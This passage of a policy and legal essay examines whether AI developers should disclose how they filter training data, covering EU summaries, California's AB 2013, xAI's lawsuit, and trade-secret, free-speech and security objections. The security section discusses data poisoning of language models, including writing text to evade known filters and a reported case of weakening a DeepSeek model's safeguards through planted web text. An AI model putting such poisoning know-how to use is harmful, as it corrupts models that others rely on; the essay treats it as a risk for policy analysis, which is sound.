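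Documentation on Hugging Face, where many open developers publish their models, is also uneven. Liang and colleagues, cited by Blankvoort and colleagues, analyzed 32,111 pages of model documentation there and found that only 44.2% of models had a model card, the standard page describing a model. The cards varied widely in structure and content. Similar gaps in dataset cards would affect filtering disclosures, because a developer that trains on someone else's filtered dataset often relies on that dataset's card to explain what was removed. Google's study of data cards found that such cards can be unreliable.

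### Why developers disclose so little

Developers have given few explanations specific to filtering. In January 2026, Google and OpenAI told the news outlet Euractiv that they were still working out what the summary required, and Mistral didn't respond. The Commission had published its template and explanatory notice nearly six months earlier. In December 2025, Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* criticised all three companies for releasing new models without meaningful summaries, although they had signed the EU's Code of Practice.

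Seven companies, including Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, declined to take part in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, and two more did not reply. One company said it didn't consider itself an AI developer, another that its staff were too busy, and a third that this kind of transparency was unsuitable for a company that sells to businesses. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses, which contradicts the third explanation.

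The Index suggests that companies may also withhold information because of copyright lawsuits over what they trained on, or because they see their data and computing power as a competitive advantage. The copyright motive applies more strongly to lists of sources than to filters, although a detailed account of a filter can also show what it let through. Neither motive explains why companies facing similar pressures score anywhere from zero to full marks, and the Index concludes that much of the difference is due to each company's own choice. This suggests that voluntary disclosure is possible, but that many companies won't offer it without more pressure, such as a mandate.

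### Compliance and the AI Office's inquiry

Public summaries are hard to find and compare. Maynard's *EU AI Act — AI training-data transparency* points out that no official register exists, and each provider publishes in its own format. Maynard also found that Google's summary answers only three of the template's six questions about sources, so a blank might mean "no" or that Google chose not to answer. The AI Accountability Lab found some summaries almost by accident, including OpenAI's, which was on a general help page about the AI Act.

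Some summaries omit information that the template plainly requires. In August the lab reported that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled. OpenAI and Anthropic, for instance, list types of site, such as research repositories and reference sites, instead of the required top domains. The lab also found no mention of measures against child sexual abuse material in the illegal content section of xAI's summary for Grok.

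Timing has improved. OpenAI dated its summary for GPT-6 Astra the day before the model went on the EU market, and Anthropic dated the one for Claude Opus 5 the day of release. In August the lab had found a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax, but by December it had also graded summaries from Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek.

The AI Accountability Lab, citing Euractiv, reports that the AI Office is investigating whether providers comply with the duty to publish summaries. The inquiry could lead to fines or make providers name the sites they crawled and replace "may include" with an account of what they did. It is less likely to produce a public description of quality filters. That would require the AI Office to insist that providers explain how they selected pages from Common Crawl, or the Commission to add a question about filtering to the template.

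## The trade-secret and free-speech objections

The European Commission's template asks for little about quality filters because the Commission wanted to protect developers' trade secrets. In the United States, Elon Musk's company xAI has argued in court that even California's AB 2013, which requires less detail about filtering, takes its trade secrets and violates its freedom of speech. Both objections concern the fifth premise of the argument for a mandate, that the burdens of disclosure are tolerable. The free-speech objection also raises the question of whether an American government may compel the disclosure at all.

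### The trade-secret argument

California law defines a trade secret as information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner has tried to keep secret. US federal law uses a similar test. LawAI, a research institute for law and AI, notes that since the Supreme Court's 1984 decision in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, trade secrets can count as property that the government may not take without compensation.

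Applied to filters, the objection has four premises:

1. A developer's filtering methods are secret.
2. They are valuable because competitors don't know them.
3. The required disclosure would reveal them.
4. The developer's loss would outweigh the public's gain.

xAI gives the fullest statement of this case by a developer in *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). It wrote that its method for cleaning data shows "what data xAI believes best improves its model's capabilities", and that competitors who knew the method could "pinpoint deficiencies in their training regimen and replicate xAI's successes". xAI argued that companies would then have less reason to invest in better methods, and that consumers would gain little because they are "far more interested in evaluating how a model performs" than in technical details about its data.

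xAI also described how it keeps these methods secret. Employees sign confidentiality agreements, and the company limits access to its datasets by role and by time.

Many individual filtering techniques are public, since several open projects have published complete recipes. But xAI cited a ruling that a novel combination of public information can be a trade secret. A developer that used only published techniques could therefore still have a trade secret in its choice of techniques, their order and their thresholds. Most commercial recipes are probably trade secrets, though not those that companies such as IBM have published.

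CAIDP, an AI policy group that supports the law, objects on its page *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) that xAI treats personal data and copyrighted works it got from others as proprietary information. This criticism applies more strongly to secrecy about sources than to secrecy about filters, which are usually the developer's own work.

The value of a secret filter depends on how much better it is than the best one a competitor could build from published methods. On general web text, Reflection's advantage over DCLM's published classifier is equivalent to about 1.35 times as much computing power, which gives some idea of the possible gap. If that held for a whole training run, a developer with the better classifier could spend $100 million on computing and match a competitor that spent $135 million.

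That is a large advantage, but it may not be typical. If *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* is right about large models and scarce text, a better filter may be worth less to some of the biggest developers. xAI gave no figure in its motion for how much its filters improve its models.

### What each level of disclosure would give away

The third premise depends on the level of disclosure. The table considers a developer whose filters really are secret and better than published ones.

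| Disclosure level | What a competitor could learn | Strength of the objection |
|---|---|---|
| 1. That filtering took place | Nothing, because every developer filters | None |
| 2. Kinds and purposes of filters | Little that it would not already assume | Weak |
| 3. Criteria and thresholds | Possibly the most valuable feature of a quality filter | Strong for quality filters, weaker for safety filters |
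| 4. Retention rates | By subject, roughly which mix of text the developer prefers; by dialect or region, almost nothing useful | Moderate for subjects, weak for social groups |
| 5. Blocklists, classifiers and code | Everything needed to run the filters | Strong |
| 6. Samples of removed text | Examples for training an imitation of the filter | Weak for small samples, strong for large ones |
| 7. Access to the data | The filter's decision on every page, and the collection itself | Strong |

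The trade-secret objection doesn't grow steadily stronger with each level of disclosure, because a single sentence can reveal a valuable method. In the DCLM experiments, changing the classifier's examples of good text moved a model's score by more than five points. If the team had kept its method secret, one sentence naming the best examples could have given a competitor much of the gain. But researchers can also use that kind of sentence to study bias, as Gururangan and colleagues did with OpenAI's description of GPT-3's filter.

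Retention rates reveal less about how to build a filter. A competitor could use the rates Reflection published for Beam to copy the balance of subjects, but would not learn which science pages Reflection's classifier kept. Rates for thousands of narrow subjects would reveal more, and a competitor could use them to copy much of what the filter selects for without seeing the filter.

Rates for social groups are less sensitive. If a developer reported that its filters kept a much smaller share of pages in one dialect than in another, an auditor would know which dialect to test, but a competitor would learn almost nothing about how to make a more capable model. A combined rate for all the filters would also hide from competitors what each filter did.

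Samples of removed pages are useful to competitors mainly in bulk. Hugging Face and the DCLM team each trained their classifiers on hundreds of thousands of documents, so a thousand removed pages would be a poor substitute for that training data.

The fourth premise compares the developer's loss with the public's gain. xAI is right that people learn more about common uses from testing, but disclosure still helps with rare subjects and with models that a customer will train further. Part of the developer's loss is also a gain for others, because competitors who copy a better filter give their customers better models. The lasting harm is a weaker incentive to develop the next filter. That harm could be serious if developers had to publish their code, but it would be close to zero if they only had to publish a table of retention rates by dialect.

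### xAI's lawsuit against California

xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. The next day it posted a short disclosure that it said revealed no trade secrets. In January it asked a federal district court for a preliminary injunction, an order that would stop California from enforcing the law while the case continued. To get one, xAI had to show that it was likely to win. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, described the law as "modest on its face" but thought the lawsuit worth following for its constitutional arguments.

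Judge Jesus Bernal denied the injunction on 4 March 2026. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), he found that xAI was entitled to sue, because it had disclosed only part of what the law might require and California had not ruled out action against it. But he also found that xAI had not shown it was likely to succeed on any of its three claims: that the law took its property, compelled its speech and was too vague.

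The property claim rests on the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for private property that it takes for public use. xAI argued that an owner's right to exclude others is the essence of a trade secret, so a law that forces publication takes the whole property. It also argued that AB 2013 upset its reasonable expectations. The company began developing models in early 2023, before the bill was introduced, and the law covers systems released since the start of 2022.

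This second argument is weaker for models that xAI developed after AB 2013 passed. In *Ruckelshaus*, the Supreme Court found no taking of data that Monsanto submitted after a 1978 law had made clear how the government could disclose it, and a developer that starts work on a model today likewise knows about AB 2013.

Bernal did not need to settle these points, because xAI had not identified its secrets clearly enough. Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic (2026) report in *Trade Secrets 2026* that he accepted that details about datasets could "hypothetically" be trade secrets, but criticised xAI's "generalized, abstract pleading". Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes a similar complaint about "generalizations and hypotheticals". xAI had acknowledged that many companies' datasets overlap. According to PPC Land, it had not alleged that its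 own datasets were unique or unusual in size, or that its cleaning methods were distinctive.

If a developer filters pretraining data by removing duplicates with MinHash and scoring pages with a published classifier, it may have nothing to lose by disclosing this. A developer with a better method of its own has a stronger trade-secret case, but it has to show that the method differs from common practice.

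xAI could reply that it can't describe a secret in a public complaint without giving it away. However, courts often let parties file sensitive material under seal, and xAI itself cited a court order that protected AI training data in a lawsuit against OpenAI. It could still supply the details as the case continues. Bernal's ruling therefore concerns what xAI had pleaded by March, and leaves open whether a filtering recipe can be a trade secret.

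xAI's claim about data cleaning was also conditional, since the company wrote that the provision would take its secrets "to the extent" that it required more than a yes or no. LawAI describes the disclosures that OpenAI and Anthropic have posted under AB 2013 as high-level and general, especially OpenAI's. If California accepts them, LawAI expects that xAI would probably have to show why its own disclosure must reveal more.

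As part of its vagueness claim, xAI also complained that it could not know whether a summary should run to "100 words or 100 pages". Bernal thought the law's list of 12 items probably gave enough guidance, but he left open whether datasets used in a system's "development" include more than the data used to train it. AB 2013 refers to both in different places. If development data is the broader category, as xAI suggested it might be, developers might have to describe the raw collections they started with, including text that their filters removed.

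xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. Its brief called the ruling "flawed from top to bottom", according to Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. The court heard the case on 18 November 2026 and had published no decision by 28 November, as Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reported. The appeal concerns only the injunction, so even a ruling for California would leave xAI free to present more evidence in the district court.

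### From compelled speech to intermediate scrutiny

xAI came closer to winning on free speech. The First Amendment limits laws that force people to speak as well as laws that silence them, and the Supreme Court has applied this to statements of fact as well as opinions. Courts normally treat a law that compels particular content as a content-based regulation, which few laws survive. The main exception is commercial speech, which gets less protection because its value lies largely in informing buyers. The category and the kind of disclosure determine which of three tests a law must pass.

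| Test | When courts use it | What the state must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | For most laws that compel particular content outside commercial speech | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest |
| Intermediate scrutiny, from *Central Hudson* (1980) | For commercial speech in general | The law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary |
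| The *Zauderer* test (1985) | For compelled commercial disclosures that are purely factual and uncontroversial | The law is reasonably related to a substantial interest and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome |

Bernal first had to decide whether the disclosures were commercial speech. In its narrowest sense, the term means speech that only proposes a transaction, such as an advertisement. xAI argued that a training-data summary proposes no transaction, and that no company would have a commercial reason to publish one. But the Ninth Circuit has also applied the term to some disclosures that inform people about an actual or possible purchase. Bernal concluded that the disclosures required by AB 2013 are probably of this kind.

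The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) quotes an example from Bernal's order that is close to the problem of filtered knowledge. A consumer might want to know whether a developer had trained a model on certain medical data, to judge whether the model was reliable for medical use. Bernal did not see this interest as political. California made the same argument on appeal and called the disclosures "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026).

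Bernal then chose intermediate scrutiny. He suggested AB 2013 might pass the *Zauderer* test, but noted that the Supreme Court had rarely used it except for misleading advertisements. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit that filed a brief with 28 scholars and civil society groups, replied that the Ninth Circuit had already extended *Zauderer* to other disclosures in a 2019 case about mobile phones. That precedent favours California on this point. *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), from the Knight Institute, a free-speech group, also argues for a relaxed test for laws that give consumers accurate information about products.

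Under intermediate scrutiny, the outcome depends largely on whether the information is useful. Bernal wrote that it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could learn anything useful from facts about a model's data. But he thought further evidence might show that high-level summaries have little value, or that the law goes further than necessary. Consumer curiosity alone generally does not justify compelling speech. He concluded that xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning, which was not enough for an injunction.

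This makes it hard for lawmakers to satisfy both objections. A statement such as "we cleaned the data to improve quality" reveals no secret but does little to help a buyer, so the state would struggle to show that requiring it serves a substantial interest. A requirement to disclose retention rates would be easier to defend, because the rates can help people anticipate gaps in a model's knowledge and choose which groups' language to test. But they would cost more to produce and, for some subjects, reveal more. AI researchers who support California told the court that undisclosed data can conceal problems such as benchmark contamination and illegal material, according to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026). AB 2013's item on data cleaning would expose few of these problems.

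A court can also uphold some parts of a disclosure law and block others. In November 2026, the Ninth Circuit allowed California to require companies to report emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, but temporarily blocked requirements to report indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk (Law360, *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*). Judges could likewise treat a requirement to state a dataset's size differently from a requirement to explain why the developer filtered it.

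### Facts about a filter and opinions about toxicity

The most relevant precedent for safety filters is *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). California had required social-media companies to report how they defined and moderated categories of content such as hate speech, extremism and misinformation. The Ninth Circuit held that this part of the law was probably unconstitutional because companies would have to describe their practices in the state's terms and so reveal their views on "intensely debated and politically fraught topics".

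The two sides in xAI's case draw different lessons from the ruling. xAI cites it as applying strict scrutiny to a law that required companies to report on their policies. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology points out that the court thought a platform's existing terms of service and moderation policies might be commercial speech. The law was different because it required companies to convey their opinions about those policies and their reasons for them.

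If a law required developers to state which text their filters treat as toxic or misleading, and why, a company might have to say whether it regards a religious text condemning homosexuality as toxic, or an article questioning official health advice as misleading. Officials and campaigners could then press it to change the filter. xAI made a broader version of this argument against AB 2013. It claimed that California wanted to influence what models say by exposing biased data, and cited a 2024 Supreme Court ruling that states may not interfere with private speech to promote their own idea of ideological balance.

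Bernal rejected this account of AB 2013. The phrase about biased data that xAI quoted came from a labour federation that supported the bill, and nothing in the law's text suggested an attempt to control models' answers. A law written to expose social bias in filters would be harder to defend against this objection. A law requiring developers to disclose retention rates by dialect or gender identity would have to name those groups or tell a regulator to choose them, and xAI could cite that choice as evidence of the purpose it alleged.

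Supporters of disclosure can reply that a filter is a working part of a product, with a word list and a threshold that exist whether or not anyone publishes them. A developer can report that its filter removed 28% of pages on sexual health without saying whether those pages deserved removal. Under AB 2013, developers also write their own statements and can add any explanation they like. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology sees no controversy about why developers clean data.

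That is true of duplicates and spam, but less so of toxicity. Xu and colleagues noted that annotators often mislabelled harmless African American English as toxic. A developer that says its filter removes "toxic" text is therefore making a contestable claim. The political dispute over "woke AI" also makes some filtering choices controversial. Still, the nonprofit cites Ninth Circuit precedent that a factual disclosure is not controversial merely because its subject is.

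A disclosure law's resemblance to the one in *X Corp.* therefore depends on whether it requires developers to disclose a filter's rule, the reason for it or its effect. Requiring them to publish existing criteria is fairly close to requiring them to publish terms of service. Requiring them to explain why they consider certain views harmful is much closer to the law that the court blocked. Retention rates are facts, and reporting them by language is uncontroversial, but reporting them by political leaning would require the company to decide which pages were left-leaning and which were right-leaning.

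On appeal, xAI singled out AB 2013's requirements to state the purpose of any cleaning and to describe how datasets serve the system's purpose. In practice, a developer can write "to improve quality," which expresses almost no opinion. The comparison with *X Corp.* becomes stronger as a law demands more specific reasons.

### General descriptions, redaction and confidential filing

Swift (2026) reports in *xAI challenge to California AI training transparency law has national significance* that xAI likens its trade secrets to the formula for Coca-Cola, while supporters of the law say it requires only an "ingredient label". A general description of training data is roughly like a food label, which names the ingredients without giving the recipe. The comparison works less well for filters, because a label doesn't list what the manufacturer took out.

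xAI cites a 2002 decision in which a federal appeals court ruled against a Massachusetts law requiring tobacco companies to disclose their products' ingredients. One judge wrote that a state should have to show "more than a possible beneficial effect" before it destroys valuable trade secrets. A disclosure law is therefore legally safer if the state can show how people would use the information.

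The European Commission says it weighed the interests of copyright holders, researchers and other companies against commercial secrecy. Under the resulting template, developers provide mostly general descriptions. They report the amount of text in wide bands and describe in general terms their measures against illegal content, but they do not have to describe how they selected data.

The Commission's distinction makes some commercial sense, since a competitor would gain more from a quality filter's criteria than from a statement that a provider removes terrorist material. But the Commission protected more than the trade-secret argument justifies. A provider could report what share of each language's text its filters kept, in bands of ten or twenty percentage points, without revealing how any filter works.

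A law can require fuller disclosure but let developers redact what is secret. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable AI models, takes this approach to the safety documents it requires. Developers may redact trade secrets, but they must describe and justify each redaction as far as they safely can and keep the unredacted text for five years. AB 2013 has no such procedure, and one of xAI's arguments against the law was that it gives developers no way to mark information as confidential.

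Redaction is weak because the developer makes the first decision about what is secret. A company could treat every threshold and retention rate as confidential, and readers could not judge whether it was right. Bernal's approach to xAI's claim suggests a standard that a regulator could apply. A company seeking to redact a fact about a filter would have to explain, in confidence, how the filter differed from common practice and what a competitor would gain.

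Under confidential filing, a developer gives the information to officials instead of the public. The Ninth Circuit considered a related arrangement in *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), which concerned an Oregon drug-pricing law under which manufacturers reported to a state agency, and the agency published the information unless it was a confidential trade secret. According to Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, the court described publications of this kind as "notably commonplace". The EU's technical documentation also goes to regulators, but they do not normally publish it.

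This arrangement answers most of the trade-secret objection if officials keep the information safe. It may also help with the free-speech objection. Bernal noted that, under *Stolfi*, laws requiring disclosure directly to the public generally face strict scrutiny unless the speech is commercial. This suggests that courts may be more lenient about reports to an agency. But the social-media companies in *X Corp.* also had to submit reports to the state, so reporting to an official does not remove the free-speech problem if the questions demand opinions on contested subjects.

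If developers only file their disclosures confidentially, customers and researchers learn nothing. A regulator could give them some information by publishing selected results, such as the share of text in each dialect that a filter keeps, while keeping the filter's criteria and code confidential. xAI would then have little basis for claiming that competitors could copy its methods, though it could still object to the state's choice of which groups to count.

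## The security objection

Someone who wants to corrupt a model, promote a product or learn something dangerous could study a published filter, just as a competitor could. Disclosure would then harm the public as well as the developer. This objection combines three claims about different people and different levels of disclosure. In the table, level 3 means criteria and thresholds, level 4 means retention rates, and level 5 means classifiers and code.

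| Claim | Who could exploit the disclosure | What they would need to know | Where the risk begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| People could plant harmful text in training data | Governments, terrorist groups and individuals who can publish text online | How the filters treat a particular piece of text | Level 3, and much greater at 5 |
| Publishers and marketers could write text to pass quality filters | Anyone who gains when a model learns their material | What the quality filter rewards | Level 3 |
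| Disclosure could reveal which hazardous subjects a filter removed or missed | People seeking dangerous knowledge, mainly from open-weight models | Which hazardous text is still in the training data | Level 4, and much greater from 5 upwards |

### Planting harmful text

Data poisoning means placing text where a developer is likely to collect it, so that a model trained on it misbehaves. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) make the fullest case for keeping filtering algorithms secret as a defence. They argue that attackers who don't know how a filter works will find it harder to write text that passes. They also recommend dividing knowledge of the filters among separate teams, although they accept that this would slow the work and might produce worse filters.

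Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues reached a similar view in *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026) after reviewing research on attacks. The research indicates that people who know how a filter works can poison data in ways it misses. Zingg and colleagues find this especially worrying because filtering is one of the few safeguards that still works after a developer releases a model's weights.

Disclosing a filter's general purpose would give an attacker little help. Disclosing its score threshold would help slightly more, but an attacker without the classifier could not tell how a given page would score. Publishing the classifier is therefore much riskier.

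Anthropic faced a similar choice when it published research on poisoning with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. It decided that the benefits outweighed the risk of encouraging attackers, partly because attackers must choose their text before the developer inspects the data, and partly because their main difficulty is getting text into the training set at all. Both reasons support publishing research on the threat, but they are also reasons for caution about publishing filters. Filters help keep attackers' text out, and a developer that publishes its filter before collecting data lets attackers study it before they choose their text.

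### Writing to pass quality filters

Website owners already write pages to rank well in search results. If they knew how quality filters score pages, they might also write pages to get into training data. A company might want models to learn flattering descriptions of its products, and a political group might want them to repeat its arguments.

In *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) mostly defend openness but accept a version of this worry. They cite Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it, and note that disclosing a metric can make it easier to game. Their argument is about AI systems in general, and they don't test it on training data.

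The harm would depend on how well the filter measures quality. If publishers had to write clearer explanations to pass, the training text would improve. But classifiers also have accidental preferences. One classifier, for example, rated shorter text as higher quality. Publishers could satisfy a preference like that without making their pages any more useful.

A single sentence naming a classifier's examples of good text might be enough for publishers to start tailoring pages to pass the filter, so the risk begins at level 3. The same sentence would help a clinic that wants models to learn from its leaflets. Publishers would struggle to tell whether a model had learned anything from a particular page, which weakens their incentive to tailor it. The likely damage is somewhat worse training text, which is more a commercial problem for the developer than a danger to the public.

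### A guide to hazardous subjects

If a developer discloses that it removed text about biological weapons, people seeking that knowledge learn little they couldn't discover by questioning the model. Detailed retention rates are more sensitive because they might show that a filter removed nearly everything about one hazard but kept a third of the text about a related one. The developer of a closed model could respond by adding other safeguards, but an open-weight developer can't withdraw copies that people have already downloaded.

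Publishing a blocklist carries a further risk, because a list of terms extracted from specialist documents, like the one O'Brien and colleagues used, could show a novice what specialists consider important. Publishing samples of removed text could be worse, because a filter gathers dangerous passages from across the web into one collection. Even if every page was already public, the developer would have done the work of finding and sorting them. The levels of disclosure that best reveal a hazard filter's mistakes are therefore the least suitable for publication.

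This argument applies to filters for hazardous subjects and is almost no reason to hide retention rates by dialect, region or occupation. Rates by language are a partial exception. Zingg and colleagues note that people more often succeed in getting harmful answers in languages with little training text, and that open data would make those languages easier to identify. But anyone can already guess most of those languages from how little web text they have.

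### What a general description gives away

Supporters of disclosure can reply that stating that a filter exists and what it is for reveals very little. Some developers already publish this information about their most sensitive filters, as OpenAI did for its 2025 open-weight model and Chen and colleagues did for their experimental filter at Anthropic.

There is some evidence that even this could help an attacker. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2025) reports tests of nine attacks on 181 image classifiers, some of which had defences against images altered to cause mistakes. Attackers did better if they knew whether the target had a defence and prepared accordingly. Against defended models, the right preparation lowered accuracy by at least another 4.6 percentage points on average for one set of images and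 1.7 points for another. Against undefended models, the corresponding figures were 49 and 25 points.

The image experiments are only loosely comparable to text filtering. Confirming that a large developer filters its web data gives attackers no new information. A filter for a particular hazard is less predictable, and disclosing one might help attackers slightly, as it did against the defended classifiers. In the image experiments, though, secrecy mainly protected models that had no defence. By analogy, a developer would have the most to lose from admitting that it had no such filter, which its customers and regulators would also want to know.

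### Ciphers, software and filters

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy obtains the whole system. Modern ciphers meet this standard by combining a public method with a secret key. If someone steals the key, the users choose a new one and keep the method.

Computer security experts have extended the principle to software. Hall and colleagues agree that hiding a system's design can make it harder to attack, but they warn against relying on secrecy as the main protection, because it can create a false sense of security. To show the danger of poisoning, Banerjee and Aarne invented a scenario in which Chinese intelligence officers steal employees' credentials at an AI company, break into its systems and work out how its filters operate. Keeping the filters unpublished would not stop these attackers, or employees who already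 have access. It would work better against terrorist groups, which Banerjee and Aarne expect to have less money and skill and to rely on poisoning public datasets.

Secrecy also keeps out people who would report mistakes. Park and Park (2026), in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, built a mathematical model of this effect. Good-faith researchers and malicious hackers choose which systems to search for flaws. If several people search the same system, person i is the first to find a flaw with probability

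w(sᵢ) / Σ w(sⱼ)

where w(s) is a weight that increases with skill, s, and the sum covers everyone searching that system. Closed systems cost more to examine, and malicious hackers tend to gain more from finding a flaw.

Suppose a flaw is worth $100,000 to a criminal and $20,000 to a good-faith researcher, and examining a closed system costs $30,000. Only criminals would look, because the researcher would lose money even if certain to find the flaw first. Park and Park prove a more general version. With each discovery weighted by the system's value, malicious hackers' share of first discoveries is larger than their share of all searchers when systems are closed, and smaller when they are open.

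The history of C4 supports the claim that outsiders find mistakes. Stranisci and Hardmeier note that C4 is unusual in being available in both filtered and unfiltered versions. Dodge and colleagues could therefore measure how disproportionately its word list removed African American English. If Google had kept the list and the unfiltered text secret, outsiders would have had little chance of finding the problem.

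But a filter, unlike a cipher, has no secret key. Anyone who knows the full rule can write text with it in mind. Hall and colleagues acknowledge that they know of no good parallel in security research for a system that becomes less useful simply because people know how it works. The closest thing a filter has to a key is its exact classifier and threshold, which a developer can keep private while disclosing the filter's purpose and retention rates.

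Flaws are also much harder to repair in a language model than in ordinary software. A software company can often fix a flaw by changing a few lines of code and sending out an update. According to Zingg and colleagues, the only way to be certain of removing a flaw from a language model is to retrain it from scratch. A developer can correct its filter for the next model, but the current one has already learned from whatever got through. Park and Park's result is less reassuring for filters than for software, because their analysis ends when someone finds a flaw and doesn't cover how long a repair takes. The result still applies fairly well to a filter that a developer will use again.

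### The record of open projects

Anyone who considers published filters dangerous should be able to point to harm from the ones already available. Zingg and colleagues list 13 models or model families, including Olmo, Apertus, Apple's OpenELM and Nvidia's Nemotron 3, as fully transparent, which requires the developer to publish its filtering code. O'Brien and colleagues also published removal rates, models and data for their filter for removing biological-weapons knowledge.

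Critics have relied mostly on experiments and scenarios. Banerjee and Aarne do describe a real case from 2025, in which a security researcher weakened the safeguards of a DeepSeek model by placing text online, but they don't connect it to a published filter. Zingg and colleagues conclude that the effect of open filtering code on poisoning is unclear, since other people can also inspect the code for signs of manipulation. They call for research on how much risk each kind of openness adds.

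Even a clean record would be only weak evidence of safety. Poisoning is hard to detect and harder to trace to a culprit, so some attacks might go unnoticed. Open models also tend to have fewer users than the leading commercial models, so they are less attractive targets. As Stranisci and Hardmeier found, most developers do not release their filtering scripts, so experience with disclosed filters on widely used models is limited. The record weakens the case for treating all disclosure as dangerous, but it can't show that the largest developers could safely publish their classifiers.

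### Restricted and delayed release

Lawmakers can address much of the risk by controlling who sees sensitive details. The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, would let developers submit certain information to the FTC without making it public, including information that "would compromise the cybersecurity of the foundation model". Details of a classifier that protects against poisoning could reasonably qualify, but retention rates by dialect should not. The bill doesn't define the phrase, so the FTC would have to decide what qualifies.

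The bill lets developers redact information for security reasons from submissions to the FTC as well as from public documents, so a developer could withhold a filter's details from the officials who are supposed to receive them in confidence. The safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice handles this better, because it gives companies far less freedom to redact their reports to the AI Office than to omit details from public summaries.

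Confidential filing is also risky because an archive of several developers' filters would be an attractive target for the intelligence agencies that Banerjee and Aarne worry about. Officials could reduce that risk by inspecting the code on the developer's premises and keeping no copy. Zingg and colleagues suggest that developers of closed models could give a government or an outside auditor selective access, although fewer people would then examine the filters.

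Another option is to delay disclosure. Security researchers commonly use coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which someone who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately and publishes it after the maker has had time to fix it. An outsider who finds a gap in a filter could follow the same procedure. Developers could also delay their own disclosures until they are less useful to attackers.

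For poisoning, the timing of data collection matters most, because nobody can tailor new pages to get into a model once its developer has collected the training text. The EU's public summary is due when a model goes on the market, which is late enough to protect that model. Disclosure could still endanger later models, because developers often reuse filters and copy them from one another. A law could let a developer keep a sensitive classifier confidential while still using it, but require publication after a maximum period.

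Coordinated disclosure would need other changes to work for filters. Hall and colleagues point out that it is often unclear whom to notify about a flaw in an AI system. A gap in a widely used dataset or blocklist could affect dozens of developers, and the person who finds it may not know who they are. Banerjee and Aarne propose a centre where AI companies and US security agencies would share information about threats. Such a centre could pass on these warnings.

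Some gaps may never be safe to describe in public. Hall and colleagues mention a suggestion that biosecurity may be a better comparison for AI than computer security, because vulnerabilities in AI and biosecurity are both hard to fix. If reviewers found that an open-weight model had learned dangerous material that the filter missed, correcting the filter would not change the copies already in circulation. A regulator could still publish how many serious gaps reviewers had found and whether the developer had closed them before training its next model.

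## Whether a disclosure duty can be checked and would change anything

The argument's last premise is that somebody can check the disclosed figures, but someone reading a table of retention rates has to trust that the developer counted correctly and reported honestly. Even accurate figures would achieve little if nobody acted on them. Shen and colleagues describe three ways data transparency laws fail. In a specification gap, the law requires companies to publish facts that don't serve its stated purpose. In an enforcement gap, nobody makes companies publish the required facts or checks that they are true. In an impact gap, companies publish true and relevant facts but carry on as before.

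### Duties that don't match their purpose

According to Shen and colleagues, the California Senate committee that examined AB 2013 hoped the bill would reduce bias, false outputs, and privacy and copyright problems. But the final law's brief item on data cleaning can't show whether a filter removed more of one group's writing than another's.

The EU's public summary, which is partly meant to help copyright holders, has a similar gap. A novelist who has opted out would want to know whether a particular book is in the training data, but can't learn that from a general description of opt-out measures. Shen and colleagues found no policy that requires developers to answer such questions.

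Retention rates would suit the aim of exposing bias better, but still imperfectly, because representative data is neither necessary nor sufficient for an unbiased model. Suppose a filter halves a dialect's share of the text from 2% to 1%, and the developer then uses each surviving page twice. The share returns to almost 2%, so the retention rate alone would wrongly suggest that the dialect was underrepresented in training. Even if a filter kept every group's text at the same rate, post-training could still teach the model to treat one dialect as rude.

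### Enforcement and the example of food labels

Supporters of data transparency often compare it to nutrition labelling, which became widespread in the United States after 1973. Shen and colleagues point out that regulators have policed those labels poorly. In random samples from 1994, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture nevertheless stopped random sampling. Between 1998 and 2008, the FDA obtained only two court injunctions for misleading labels. Competitors can sue each other, as the juice company POM Wonderful sued Coca-Cola over a pomegranate drink, but consumers have no such right under federal law.

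Filtering claims are harder to check than vitamin claims. A laboratory can measure the vitamin C in a carton of juice, but nobody can tell from a finished model what share of the data its developer kept after filtering. Food agencies also employ many scientists, while few government agencies have AI experts. But AI regulators would have far less to check. Food regulators face hundreds of thousands of claims, while the AI Accountability Lab's list of published and missing EU summaries has fewer than 130 entries. A small expert team could inspect a fair share of them.

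California has no such team. Shen and colleagues expect the state to enforce AB 2013 through its Unfair Competition Law, under which the attorney general can seek up to $2,500 per violation. Private plaintiffs would have to show that the failure to disclose cost them money, and they could not collect penalties. Someone whose dialect a model handles badly would struggle to show such a loss.

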